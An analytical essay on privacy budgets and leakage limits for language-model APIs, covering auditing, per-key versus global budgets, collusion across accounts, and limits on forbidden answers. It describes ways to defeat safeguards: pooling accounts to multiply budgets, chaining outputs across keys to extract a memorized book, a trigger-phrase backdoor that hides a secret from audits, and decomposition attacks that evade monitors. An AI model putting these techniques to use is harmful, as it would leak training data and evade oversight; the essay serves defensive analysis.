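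true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ,

so an attack that does better than this refutes the stated ε.

The choice of canaries strongly affects how much leakage an audit detects. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) ended each canary with a token that was unlikely to appear there. In the strongest version, the token appeared nowhere else in the training data. On one model trained without noise, the attack identified 49.6% of the inserted examples with these canaries and 4.2% with earlier ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the examples that had not been inserted. Ignoring δ and sampling error, the new result implies an ε of at least ln 49.6, or about 3.9, and the earlier result implies at least 1.4.

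When Panda and colleagues audited a model with a stated ε of 4, they measured an ε of about 1. The real privacy loss may be well below 4, or a better attack might have found more. An audit can show that a stated ε is too low but not that it is correct.

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, used a language model to generate canaries at a high temperature, which makes them unusual but still similar to real text. Attacks on fine-tuned models were stronger with these canaries than with earlier ones. The main results concern models trained without differential privacy, so they are better evidence of how much ordinary fine-tuning leaks than of whether DP-SGD's guarantees are accurate.

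Audits based on membership inference are also a poor guide to extraction. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, one membership score was barely better than chance at predicting which planted secrets an attacker could extract (0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Che and colleagues built a model that reveals a secret after a trigger phrase but gives normal probabilities when an auditor tests the secret document itself. One prompt extracted the secret verbatim, yet the standard audits found nothing wrong. Hiding a secret this way requires control of the training run, so the case matters mostly when the auditor doesn't trust the provider.

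### Protecting only the secrets

Ganesh and colleagues argue that differential privacy is stricter than some organizations need. They imagine a trading company that trains a code-completion model on its own programs. The company can let employees know that a secret trading algorithm exists, as long as the model doesn't reveal how it works. It may also care much less about protecting a file of routine utilities.

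An alternative, secret protection, sets a separate limit for each secret. If an attacker's chance of guessing the secret beforehand is at most p, their chance after seeing the model must be at most r. For its trading algorithm, the company might allow a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand. By the reconstruction formula, an ε of about 6.9 is enough to meet that limit, although it would be a weak guarantee against membership inference.

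A secret that appears in many files needs more noise, so the method samples each file at a rate set to limit how often each secret appears in training. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, this required about an eighth of the noise that DP-SGD needed on the full dataset, and the test loss was about 7.5% lower.

But someone first has to list the secrets and find every example that contains them. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest part of using their definition, and they did not test methods for doing it. A company might do this for its own code by tracing which files import which libraries. A provider training on trillions of tokens of web text would have to recognize private facts about people it has never heard of.

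## Budgets per key, per user and per record

A provider that adds noise to each answer has to keep a privacy ledger while the service runs and decide which answers go on the same ledger. It could keep a separate ledger for each API key, customer or training record, or a single one for everybody.

### What pooled keys can learn

Suppose the hospital gives each API key a budget of ε = 1. That limits what each key's holder can learn alone, but if the holders of 1,000 keys pool their answers, their combined budget is ε = 1,000 under the basic rule. Concentrated accounting lowers the total only to about 650 at δ = 10⁻⁵, still far too large to rule anything out.

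The holders can average away the noise, just as one attacker can by repeating a question. If each holder asks once for the number of diabetes patients and gets fresh noise, the average of their answers is typically off by about 0.045, so rounding it gives the exact count.

To keep the joint total at ε = 1, the hospital could allow each key only 0.001 under the basic rule, or about 0.0065 with concentrated accounting. At 0.001, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1,400. An honest researcher with one key would get a useless answer because the other 999 keys might belong to accomplices.

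Pooling keys also weakens caps on undefended models. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of extracting a passage, a cap of 100 requests per key gives an attacker with one key a 0.01% chance of success. An attacker with 1,000 keys can make 100,000 requests and has about a 9.5% chance. Keeping that chance at 1% would require a cap of about ten requests per key.

Token caps have the same weakness. Under a permanent cap of 1,000 output tokens per key, an attacker with 111 keys can extract the 111,000 tokens of the first *Harry Potter* book from a model that has memorized it, by pasting the text from one key's answers into the next key's prompt.

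### How many accounts one attacker can have

A thousand accounts is a small number by recent standards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

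Anthropic later made similar accusations against Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports over 151 million from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so both totals may include some of the same exchanges.

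| Accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whole campaigns | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| Alibaba, at the peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | Under 860 a day |

These averages hide differences between accounts, but they show that a limit per account would have achieved little. A lifetime cap of 1,000 requests would not have stopped the average account in the first campaigns. At the peak, the average Alibaba account needed fewer than 1,000 requests a day, so it would have stayed well under a daily cap of 10,000.

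The campaigns targeted the model's abilities, such as reasoning, coding and using software tools. CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) likewise describes the later cases as attempts to extract and replicate Claude's capabilities. These campaigns aren't evidence that anyone has used thousands of accounts to extract training data, but someone who wanted to could get accounts the same way.

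A provider could try to identify accounts run by the same party and count their queries against one budget. Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing among DeepSeek's accounts. But the provider may find such links only after it has answered thousands of queries, and it can't undo the privacy loss from those answers. Each account it fails to link adds another full budget to the attacker's total.

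Accounts also don't always correspond to individual people. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. If the provider gave the whole network a single query budget, those customers would lose access along with the attacker when it ran out.

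### One budget for everyone

The provider can avoid the problem by counting the privacy loss from all customers' answers toward a single total. The privacy guarantee then holds even if every customer is working for the same attacker.

The drawback is that customers use up each other's budget. If the provider allows 10,000 requests under a total ε of 10, all customers share those requests for as long as the answers depend on the same training data. One organization on Anthropic's Start tier could use them up in two and a half minutes. Ordinary customers would soon exhaust the budget through normal use, and a competitor could exhaust it deliberately to shut down the service.

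*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) describes the same problem in company databases, where an outside researcher with few privileges can use up the whole budget before the company's own analysts run any queries.

A cap for each account within the global budget prevents one account from using up the whole budget. But with a global ε of 10 and a cap of 0.1 per account, an attacker with 100 accounts can still use it all and leave other users unable to query the service. The global budget does still protect the training data from colluding accounts.

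### Analysts who are supposed to keep their answers to themselves

Zhang and He consider the case where laws or regulations forbid analysts from sharing their answers. Their definition, multi-analyst differential privacy, applies the usual inequality separately to the answers each analyst i receives, with separate parameters εᵢ and δᵢ. A trusted analyst can have a larger εᵢ than an outsider. If all the analysts break the rules and pool their answers, the total ε is between the largest εᵢ and the sum of all the εᵢ.

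Zhang and He's system, DProvDB, keeps the total close to the largest εᵢ when analysts query the same data. Suppose the hospital wants Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 in a doctor's count of diabetes patients, and 20 in an outside researcher's count.

1. The hospital computes the true count once and adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The doctor gets this answer.
2. It takes the doctor's noisy answer, without going back to the patients' files, and adds more noise with variance 20² − 10² = 300.
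3. The researcher gets the result, whose total noise has a standard deviation of 20.

If the doctor and the researcher compare answers, the researcher's adds nothing, because it is the doctor's answer plus extra random noise. If 1,000 researchers average their answers, the extra noise nearly cancels, but the noise in the doctor's answer remains, so the average is still typically off by 10. With independent noise for each researcher, the average would typically be off by about 0.6.

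When an analyst wants a more accurate answer than DProvDB has prepared, the system uses only the additional privacy budget needed to make up the difference. In one of Zhang and He's examples, one analyst asks for data at ε = 0.5, and a second asks for the same data at 0.3 and later at 0.7. With separate noisy answers, the total privacy loss would be 1.5 if the two colluded. DProvDB uses 0.5 for the first request, nothing for the second and 0.2 for the third, for a total of 0.7.

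DProvDB saves privacy budget only when it can answer many different questions from the same table of noisy counts, such as counts by age, gender and education. The privacy losses from different tables still add up. API customers can send a language model any prompt, so the provider can't prepare a table that covers their questions.

The closest equivalent for a language model is private training, because every customer's answers then come from the same noisy weights. Adding noise to each answer separately loses this advantage unless customers send the same prompt.

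### LinkedIn's monthly budgets

Some real services give each analyst a privacy budget. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes one that tells marketers which articles and topics interest particular groups of LinkedIn members. A marketer might ask for the 50 articles that engineers in San Francisco read most.

LinkedIn wanted to prevent attacks that subtract one answer from another. If a marketer asks for the top articles among chief executives in India, then among chief executives in India or at LinkedIn, the difference between the answers could show what one person read. LinkedIn therefore adds noise to the counts and limits each analyst's use in two ways.

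| Budget | What it counts | Monthly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Results returned; an article with its count usually costs two units | 3,000 |
| Calls | Queries for which the system has no complete list of possible answers in advance | 30 |

The call budget exists because those queries carry a tiny risk of showing a result that came from a single member. About 30 lists of 50 articles use up both budgets.

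Each unit of information has an ε of 0.15. The basic rule would give a monthly total of 450, but LinkedIn uses a tighter composition theorem for the kinds of noise it adds, which gives ε = 34.9 with δ = 7 × 10⁻⁹. That still allows one member's data to change the probability of some results by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee means little above ε = 1, but say a small ε might allow an analyst only one top-ten list.

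The team chose the limits partly by looking at how customers used the service. An information budget of 3,000 left more than 93% of analysts unaffected, and a limit of 30 calls left more than 95% unaffected. The team also considered specific attacks. If the data stayed the same for 30 days and an analyst asked for the same count every day, the average of the answers would round to the true count about 11% of the time. These calculations are more informative about the likely risk than an ε of 34.9, but they cover only the attacks the team thought of.

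LinkedIn assumes that analysts don't collude. Analysts who pooled their answers would in effect multiply their budgets, as Rogers and colleagues point out. By their formula, ten colluding analysts would have a total ε of about 168. The system prevents the simplest form of pooling by giving the same noisy answer to everyone who asks the same question on the same day.

The assumption was more reasonable for LinkedIn than it would be for a public model API. In 2020, LinkedIn's service was open only to trusted partners, who gave their own customers a fixed interface that prevented them from rewording queries freely. On a public API, someone who opens 20,000 fraudulent accounts has no reason to follow a rule against sharing answers.

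LinkedIn's service also suits differential privacy for reasons that don't apply to language models. One member can change a count of distinct readers by at most 1, so LinkedIn can calculate how much noise to add. The noise has a standard deviation of about 19, which hardly matters if thousands of people read an article. A marketer can plan a campaign with a few hundred such counts, whereas a chatbot releases hundreds of tokens in one reply.

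The budgets refresh every month because LinkedIn keeps the underlying data for only 30 days. A model's weights depend on the same training data for as long as the provider offers the model, so a monthly refresh would let the privacy loss grow each month. Even at LinkedIn, the monthly budget doesn't limit what analysts learn over a year about someone who reads articles every week.

### Budgets that belong to the data

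A provider can also attach budgets to the data records rather than to users. The number of accounts then doesn't matter, because queries from every account count against the same records' budgets.

Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, point out that ordinary accounting charges many people for questions that barely involve them. If the hospital publishes a noisy count of diabetes patients, the standard rule charges every patient, although the count would be the same without those who don't have diabetes. Individual accounting charges each record only for the effect that its own contents could have. If the hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a record that contributes q to the total costs

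ρ = q²/(2σ²).

For a count, q is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose σ is 10 and the hospital limits each record to a total ρ of 0.05, which gives an ε of about 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Each count that includes a patient adds 0.005 to that patient's ρ. Under the standard rule, the hospital has to stop after ten counts of any kind. If it uses individual accounting instead, it can keep answering questions indefinitely, but it leaves out any patient who has already been included in ten counts. Someone with three diagnoses might never reach the limit, even if researchers ask about hundreds of different diseases.

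These charges depend on earlier answers because researchers choose their questions as they go, so Feldman and Zrnic use a privacy filter for each record. The guarantee still holds when records are removed, because whether Alice's record is in use depends only on her own data and the published answers. Deleting her record therefore doesn't change which other patients the hospital leaves out.

Under this scheme, no one is refused an answer, but the answers can become wrong. After ten counts of diabetes patients, every patient with diabetes has reached the limit, and the eleventh count is noise around zero. An attacker could ruin the statistics on diabetes this way without affecting those on unrelated diseases. The hospital also has to keep each patient's remaining budget secret, because a drop after a count of diabetes patients would reveal that the patient has diabetes.

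### Sage and blocks of data

In *Privacy Accounting and Quality Control in the Sage Differentially Private ML Platform*, Lécuyer, Spahn and colleagues set budgets for larger blocks of data, such as everything a company collects in one day. Their system, Sage, manages repeated model training as new data arrives. It subtracts each training run's privacy loss only from the budgets of the blocks that the run uses. When a block reaches its limit, Sage permanently stops using it, while new blocks start with a full budget.

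Suppose a company limits each day's block of data to ε = 1 and trains a new model every week on the latest 28 days of data, at ε = 0.25 per model. Each block uses up its budget after four training runs and then drops out of the window, so the company can keep training new models indefinitely. If it used one budget of ε = 1 for the whole stream, it would have to stop after four weeks, even though new data keeps arriving.

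Lécuyer and colleagues prove that the privacy loss for the whole stream is no larger than the loss for its most heavily used block. This holds because each record belongs to only one block. But if Alice sends messages on 30 different days, her data is in 30 blocks and the limit for all her messages together is 30. Sage could instead make each user's data a separate block, but existing users would not get a fresh budget when new data arrived. Lécuyer and colleagues mostly study guarantees for individual data points, which they consider practical enough for large companies to use.

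They also mention keeping separate budgets for different developers or regions if a company is willing to assume they won't collude. Separate budgets bring back the problem of pooled answers, but the company at least knows who its developers are.

### What per-record budgets would require of a language model

A noisy count uses only the records in one group, and a Sage training run uses only the blocks selected for it, but an answer from an ordinary language model depends on weights trained on all the records. If the provider deducted privacy loss from the budget of every record that an answer depends on, each token would reduce every record's budget, and the per-record budgets would amount to one global budget.

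To deduct less from each record's budget, the provider would need a proven limit on how much that record could influence each answer, and nobody has a useful one for a model trained without noise. The provider would also need a way to stop using records whose budgets had run out. The hospital can leave a patient out of its next count, but a model's weights still reflect a document after the provider deletes the file. In general, the provider can be certain of removing that influence only by retraining the model without the document. A provider with billions of training sequences can't retrain its model whenever one of them reaches its limit.

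Training separate models on separate blocks would make removal easier, since the provider could switch off the model for a block whose budget has run out. But in a method such as PATE, all the models vote on every answer, so every answer uses every block. To save budget, the provider would have to consult only a few models per question, and the answers would draw on less of the training data.

A system that looks up documents to answer each question seems closer to Sage, because it reads only a few documents at a time. But Sage's proof assumes that the choice of blocks depends on earlier answers and not directly on the private data. A search engine chooses documents by their contents, so the choice could reveal something about those contents, and the provider would have to protect that step too.

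Both kinds of accounting are easier to apply to training than to queries. Sage deducts from the privacy budget for each privately trained model, not for later queries to it. Feldman and Zrnic apply individual accounting to private gradient descent, where a record uses less of its budget when its gradient is short. A gradient one tenth as long as the clipping limit uses 1% as much budget as one at the limit.

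### Charging a price instead of setting a limit

A strict budget eventually shuts out honest customers, so a provider might prefer to require more computation from suspicious users. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) do this with an estimate from differential privacy in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*. They wanted to stop people from copying an image classifier by collecting its labels, not specifically to stop training-data extraction.

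1. The provider trains a set of PATE models on separate parts of its training data. When a customer sends an image, it measures how much these models disagree about the label. More disagreement means a higher estimated privacy cost.
2. It adds this cost to the customer's total and compares the total with what a typical customer would have after the same number of queries.
3. It sends the customer a puzzle, which is to find a string of characters that makes the output of a hash function start with a given number of zeros. Each additional zero in binary doubles the average work, but the provider can check a solution with a single calculation.
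4. Once the customer solves the puzzle, the provider returns the original model's answer without any noise.

The time needed to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with the customer's excess cost, doubling about every 93 units with the setting used in the experiments. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, on which the provider's own model was 95.6% accurate.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of the copied model |
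|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
| Attacker with similar images (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |
| Attacker with images from another dataset (Knockoff) | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with artificial images (DataFree) | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles slowed the Knockoff attack by a factor of about 160 but hardly affected MixMatch, which produced the best copy with the fewest queries. MixMatch queried the model with images like an ordinary user's, so the estimated privacy loss didn't reveal the attack. Dziedzic and colleagues note that attackers may find it hard to collect such images. However, someone extracting text from a language model may need only the opening words of a document.

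The estimated privacy loss describes a noisy vote among the PATE models, but the customer receives a noiseless answer from a different model, so the estimate doesn't bound what the answers reveal. Suppose Alice's phone number appears in one part of the training data. Nearly all the PATE models might agree on some common continuation, which gives a low estimate, even though the main model has memorized the number and returns it. The ordinary user's total in the table, about 25,000, would be too large to guarantee anything even as a bound for the noisy vote.

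Using several accounts can also shorten the puzzles. A customer with an excess cost of 930 faces a puzzle about 1,000 times as long as a customer with no excess would. If the customer spreads the excess over ten accounts, each puzzle is only about twice as long as it would be with no excess. Dziedzic and colleagues say that every account still has to solve its own puzzles. They also suggest basing the difficulty on each query alone so that splitting wouldn't help, but they left testing this to future work.

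A privacy budget sets a total that an attacker can't exceed, however much money or computing they have. Requiring a computational puzzle for each request sets no such limit, and it works best against attacks that need many requests. If each puzzle takes one second of computing, the 693,000 attempts needed for even odds of extracting a passage that the model returns once in a million requests would take eight days on one machine, or about 12 minutes on 1,000 machines. A passage that the model returns on the first request would take one second.

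## Facts pieced together from many answers

An attacker may be able to learn something about Alice without extracting any passage of training text, by combining clues from several answers that are each harmless alone. If all the clues come from Alice's own record, composition already limits what the attacker can learn, which is why nobody can reliably learn her diagnosis by subtracting one of the hospital's noisy counts from another. But the clues can also come from other people's records, or from a pattern across thousands of them. Differential privacy doesn't aim to prevent this, because it limits only the influence of any one record.

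### What a study of smokers reveals

The standard example is a smoking study that leads an insurer to raise the premium of Alice, a smoker. Suppose researchers follow 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers, and 1,500 of the smokers and 100 of the non-smokers develop lung cancer. They publish both counts with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, so each is typically off by about 14. The published risk for smokers is still 15%, give or take about 0.14 percentage points. An insurer who had assumed the average risk of 8% for everyone now assumes 15% for Alice.

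Alice's own record could have changed that 15% by only about 0.01 percentage points, so withholding it would not have helped her. More noise would help only if it hid the link between smoking and cancer. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that older methods compared what people know before and after a release. By that standard, even the discovery that smoking causes cancer violates smokers' privacy.

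Language models learn many patterns of this kind, such as what each job usually pays. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) studies AI assistants that answer employees' questions about company records. It proves that no mechanism can stop someone from guessing a colleague's salary from their job title if the two are correlated. Differential privacy limits only how much the model can improve that guess. If job titles alone predict the right salary band 70% of the time, training on a colleague's record with ε = 0.1 can raise this to at most 75%.

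(Fazlija and colleagues state both results as limits on the same "advantage", which can't be right, because the lower limit can be close to 1 while the upper limit is close to 0. The results are compatible if the upper limit covers only the excess, as the paper's own explanation suggests.)

### Why a useful release always reveals something

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that this is impossible. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, illustrate this with a parable. Suppose people's exact heights are secret, and an attacker knows that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals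 little about her height. But if a database publishes women's average heights by nationality, the attacker can calculate Gross's height, even if the database doesn't include her.

Adding noise to the average barely helps. If all heights lie within a range of 100 centimetres, one woman can change the average of 10,000 women by at most 0.01 centimetres. At ε = 0.1, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of only about 0.14 centimetres.

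Dwork and Naor's proof works for any secret. Suppose the hospital is about to publish a count of 4182, which nobody can guess, and Alice's PIN is 3056. Someone who knows both numbers adds them digit by digit, ignoring carries, and gets 7138. Nobody can learn anything about the PIN from 7138 alone, because any PIN could have produced it. Once the hospital publishes the count, anyone who has 7138 can use the count as a key, subtracting it the same way to recover the PIN. Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes to extend this to noisy releases, so that slightly different versions of the published figures produce the same key.

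They admit that such an attacker is arguably contrived, since someone has to supply exactly the right outside information. But the theorem rules out any absolute promise, and they write that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". Encryption avoids the problem because the recipient of a message has a key and an eavesdropper doesn't. With a database, the person who should learn something is also the person who might misuse it, and the same is true of an API's customers.

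Dwork and Naor therefore defend differential privacy as a relative guarantee. A harmful disclosure may still happen, but a person's decision to take part makes it only slightly more likely.

### The argument over correlated records

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that no useful release protects privacy without some assumption about how the data was generated. Suppose only two databases are possible, and Alice has diabetes in one but not the other. A release that reliably distinguishes them would reveal whether she has diabetes. This example is unrealistic, but real records are often correlated in less extreme ways.

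Suppose a contagious disease has infected either all ten people in Alice's household or none, and an attacker considers both equally likely. The hospital publishes the household's case count with Laplace noise at ε = 0.5. A published figure of 10 is e⁵ (about 148) times as likely if everyone is infected as if nobody is, so the attacker becomes 99.3% sure that Alice has the disease. If her record were unrelated to the others, the attacker could be at most 62% sure. Leaving her record out hardly helps, because a published figure of 9 for the rest of the household would still make the attacker 98.9% sure.

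Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, conclude that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. They used friendships on Gowalla, a location-sharing network, to infer users' sensitive locations from differentially private answers. They propose adding more noise when records depend on each other.

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments that the guarantee needs no such assumption. It means that nothing bad will happen because someone took part, even when records are correlated. It protects the data that comes from a person, but not everything that other data reveals about them. Mittal answered that removing your genome from a database may not keep it secret if a close relative's genome is still there. McSherry agreed, but said the information then isn't only yours, and asked whether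 you have the right to suppress your relative's contribution.

McSherry is right about what the theorem says, and Mittal has a point that users may expect more from it. But the proposed remedy assumes that the database's owner knows exactly how strongly each pair of records is related. Changchang Liu also acknowledged that their measure of leakage stays above zero even at ε = 0, when the answers reveal nothing, because the friendships alone are informative. Some of the measured leakage therefore doesn't come from the release.

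In 2021, ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, defended the use of differential privacy in the US census. Critics had found that they could predict voters' ethnicity from names and addresses about as accurately with differentially private census data as with the older data. *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, the researchers' reply, argues that treating such predictions as violations would "define science to be a privacy attack". It says the predictions don't expose anyone's census response, because they rest on patterns in the population and change if the voter moves house.

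### A budget for a forbidden answer

A provider may still want to keep certain facts from its customers, however many records contain them. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, point out that people can assemble harmful knowledge from answers that are each acceptable. They propose to budget that knowledge directly. The provider writes down a forbidden question and the answers to it that users must not learn. If a user's belief in a forbidden answer rises from p to p′, the leakage is

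p′ ln(p′/p).

A rise from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the user still considers the answer unlikely.

The provider must keep the average leakage of each reply below a limit b, whichever question the user asks and whatever they believed beforehand, within a set of beliefs that the provider assumes. (Glukhov and colleagues call the limit ε, but it isn't the ε of differential privacy.) Over k replies, their composition theorem gives

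total leakage ≤ kb + Σⱼ I(Yⱼ; Y₁, …, Yⱼ₋₁ | A),

where Yⱼ is the jth reply, A is the answer to the forbidden question, and the sum runs from j = 2 to k. The sum measures how much the replies reveal about one another to someone who already knows A.

To see why the theorem needs this term, suppose a company plans to buy a firm in either Oslo or Lyon, and the provider forbids revealing which. The company tossed a coin to decide which firm to call Falcon and which to call Heron. One reply calls the takeover Project Falcon, and another places Falcon in Oslo. Either reply alone leaves each city at 50% probability, so it leaks nothing, but together they reveal the target, a leakage of ln 2, or about 0.69. For someone who already knows the target is in Oslo, one reply completely determines the other, so the dependence term is also ln 2.

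Differential privacy's composition theorems don't need an extra term for facts pieced together from many answers, because each answer's ε already holds against an attacker who knows everything else, including the earlier answers.

Glukhov and colleagues say that the term is zero if the forbidden answer fully determines the replies, but their bound can be too low in that case. Suppose there are eleven equally likely targets, and only the name of the Oslo firm, the one Nordic shipping company on the list, is forbidden. Five of the others are Nordic but not in shipping, and five are shipping companies from elsewhere. Users can ask only whether the target is Nordic and whether it is in shipping. Each reply leaks 0.055 on average, since a "yes" raises the user's estimated probability that the target is the Oslo firm only from 9% to 17%. Two "yes" replies identify it with certainty. The average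 leakage from both replies is 0.218, about twice the theorem's bound of 0.110.

The last step of the proof is wrong because it sums over all possible answers, although the leakage includes only forbidden ones. The theorem holds if the provider forbids every possible answer, as in the example with two firms. The leakage is then ordinary mutual information, the measure used in PAC privacy.

### Withholding answers at random

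Glukhov and colleagues also describe a mechanism that keeps each reply within the limit. It returns the model's reply with probability

t = b/L (or 1, if b is larger than L),

and otherwise returns an empty one. L is the highest average leakage that any single reply could have without protection. The decision to withhold doesn't depend on what the model would have said, so an empty reply reveals nothing.

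The mechanism severely limits what ordinary users receive. Suppose a direct reply could settle a forbidden question with two equally likely answers, so that L is 0.69, and the provider allows a total leakage of 0.1 over 10,000 requests. Even with no dependence between replies, b is 0.00001, and the mechanism returns only about one real reply per 69,000 requests. About 87% of customers who used all 10,000 requests would receive no real reply. A smaller query budget wouldn't help, because a customer who uses all of it gets 0.1/0.69, or about 0.14 real replies on average, whatever the budget's size.

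If empty replies are worthless, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever the provider applies the mechanism. The provider could apply it only to suspicious questions but would have to recognize them, and the clues that someone pieces together may look harmless.

No other mechanism can avoid this conflict entirely. Glukhov and colleagues prove that what an ordinary user can learn about their own question is at most b, plus the uncertainty that would remain about that question if they knew the forbidden answer, plus what the reply reveals about permitted answers. The limit need not affect someone asking about the weather in Oslo, but an employee of the Oslo firm who wants to know whether it is about to be sold is asking the forbidden question.

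*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a less drastic approach, which trains models to answer questions that have both legitimate and harmful uses, but to include only permissible content. This preserves much more of the service's usefulness, but it doesn't limit what someone can learn by combining several permissible replies.

### What the provider has to assume

Limits on forbidden answers can cover facts that differential privacy leaves unprotected, but they rest on stronger assumptions.

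| | Differential privacy | Limit on forbidden answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider must define | What counts as one record | Every forbidden question and its forbidden answers |
| What users may already know | Anything | Only what the provider's assumed beliefs include |
| How users may choose questions | Based on earlier answers | In advance |
| What the guarantee covers | All outputs, apart from the slack δ | The average over replies |
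| Facts found in many records | Little or no protection | Covered if they are on the list |

The assumption about users' beliefs is the hardest to defend. A user who already has the company's list of code names learns the target from one mention of Project Falcon. The limit doesn't apply to that user if their beliefs aren't among those the provider assumed. The provider can't include every possible belief, because Dwork and Naor's theorem shows that any useful reply could give someone the last fact they need to work out the secret.

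Listing every private fact in the training data is as impractical here as it is for protecting secrets. Even when a secret is known, its leakage is hard to measure. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that acceptable replies can carry information about a secret in the prompt, and that a judge reading only the text would miss it.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn leakage into a number of queries. If a secret has K equally likely values and each reply leaks at most I bits about it, an attacker who accepts an error rate of e needs at least

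((1 − e) log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. A random ten-digit phone number has 33.2 bits. If each reply leaks at most 0.001 bits, 10,000 requests leak at most 10 bits in total, which limits the attacker's chance of success to about 33%.

A provider would need this kind of calculation to justify a query budget, but it assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is known, which excludes cases like the code names. It also needs an upper limit on I, whereas Kaneko and Baldwin's methods for estimating I from data give lower limits. Their simpler formula, log₂(1/e)/I, fails for yes-or-no secrets. One truthful reply leaks one bit and fully reveals the secret, yet the formula gives a minimum of ten replies for an error rate of one in 1,000.

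*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) avoids listing secrets by subtracting from a budget what each reply reveals about a user's private documents. In one test, the system without a budget revealed a planted code in reply to 46 of 48 questions designed to extract it. With a budget of 16 nats, the paper's main method never revealed the code. The guarantee is much weaker than this result, because 16 nats (about 23 bits) is enough to identify one of nearly nine million possibilities. The method also protects only documents that a user supplies, not training data.

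Any such ledger must also add up the replies that reach the same attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor that blocks few ordinary requests will eventually let attackers succeed if they can keep retrying under identities the provider can't link.
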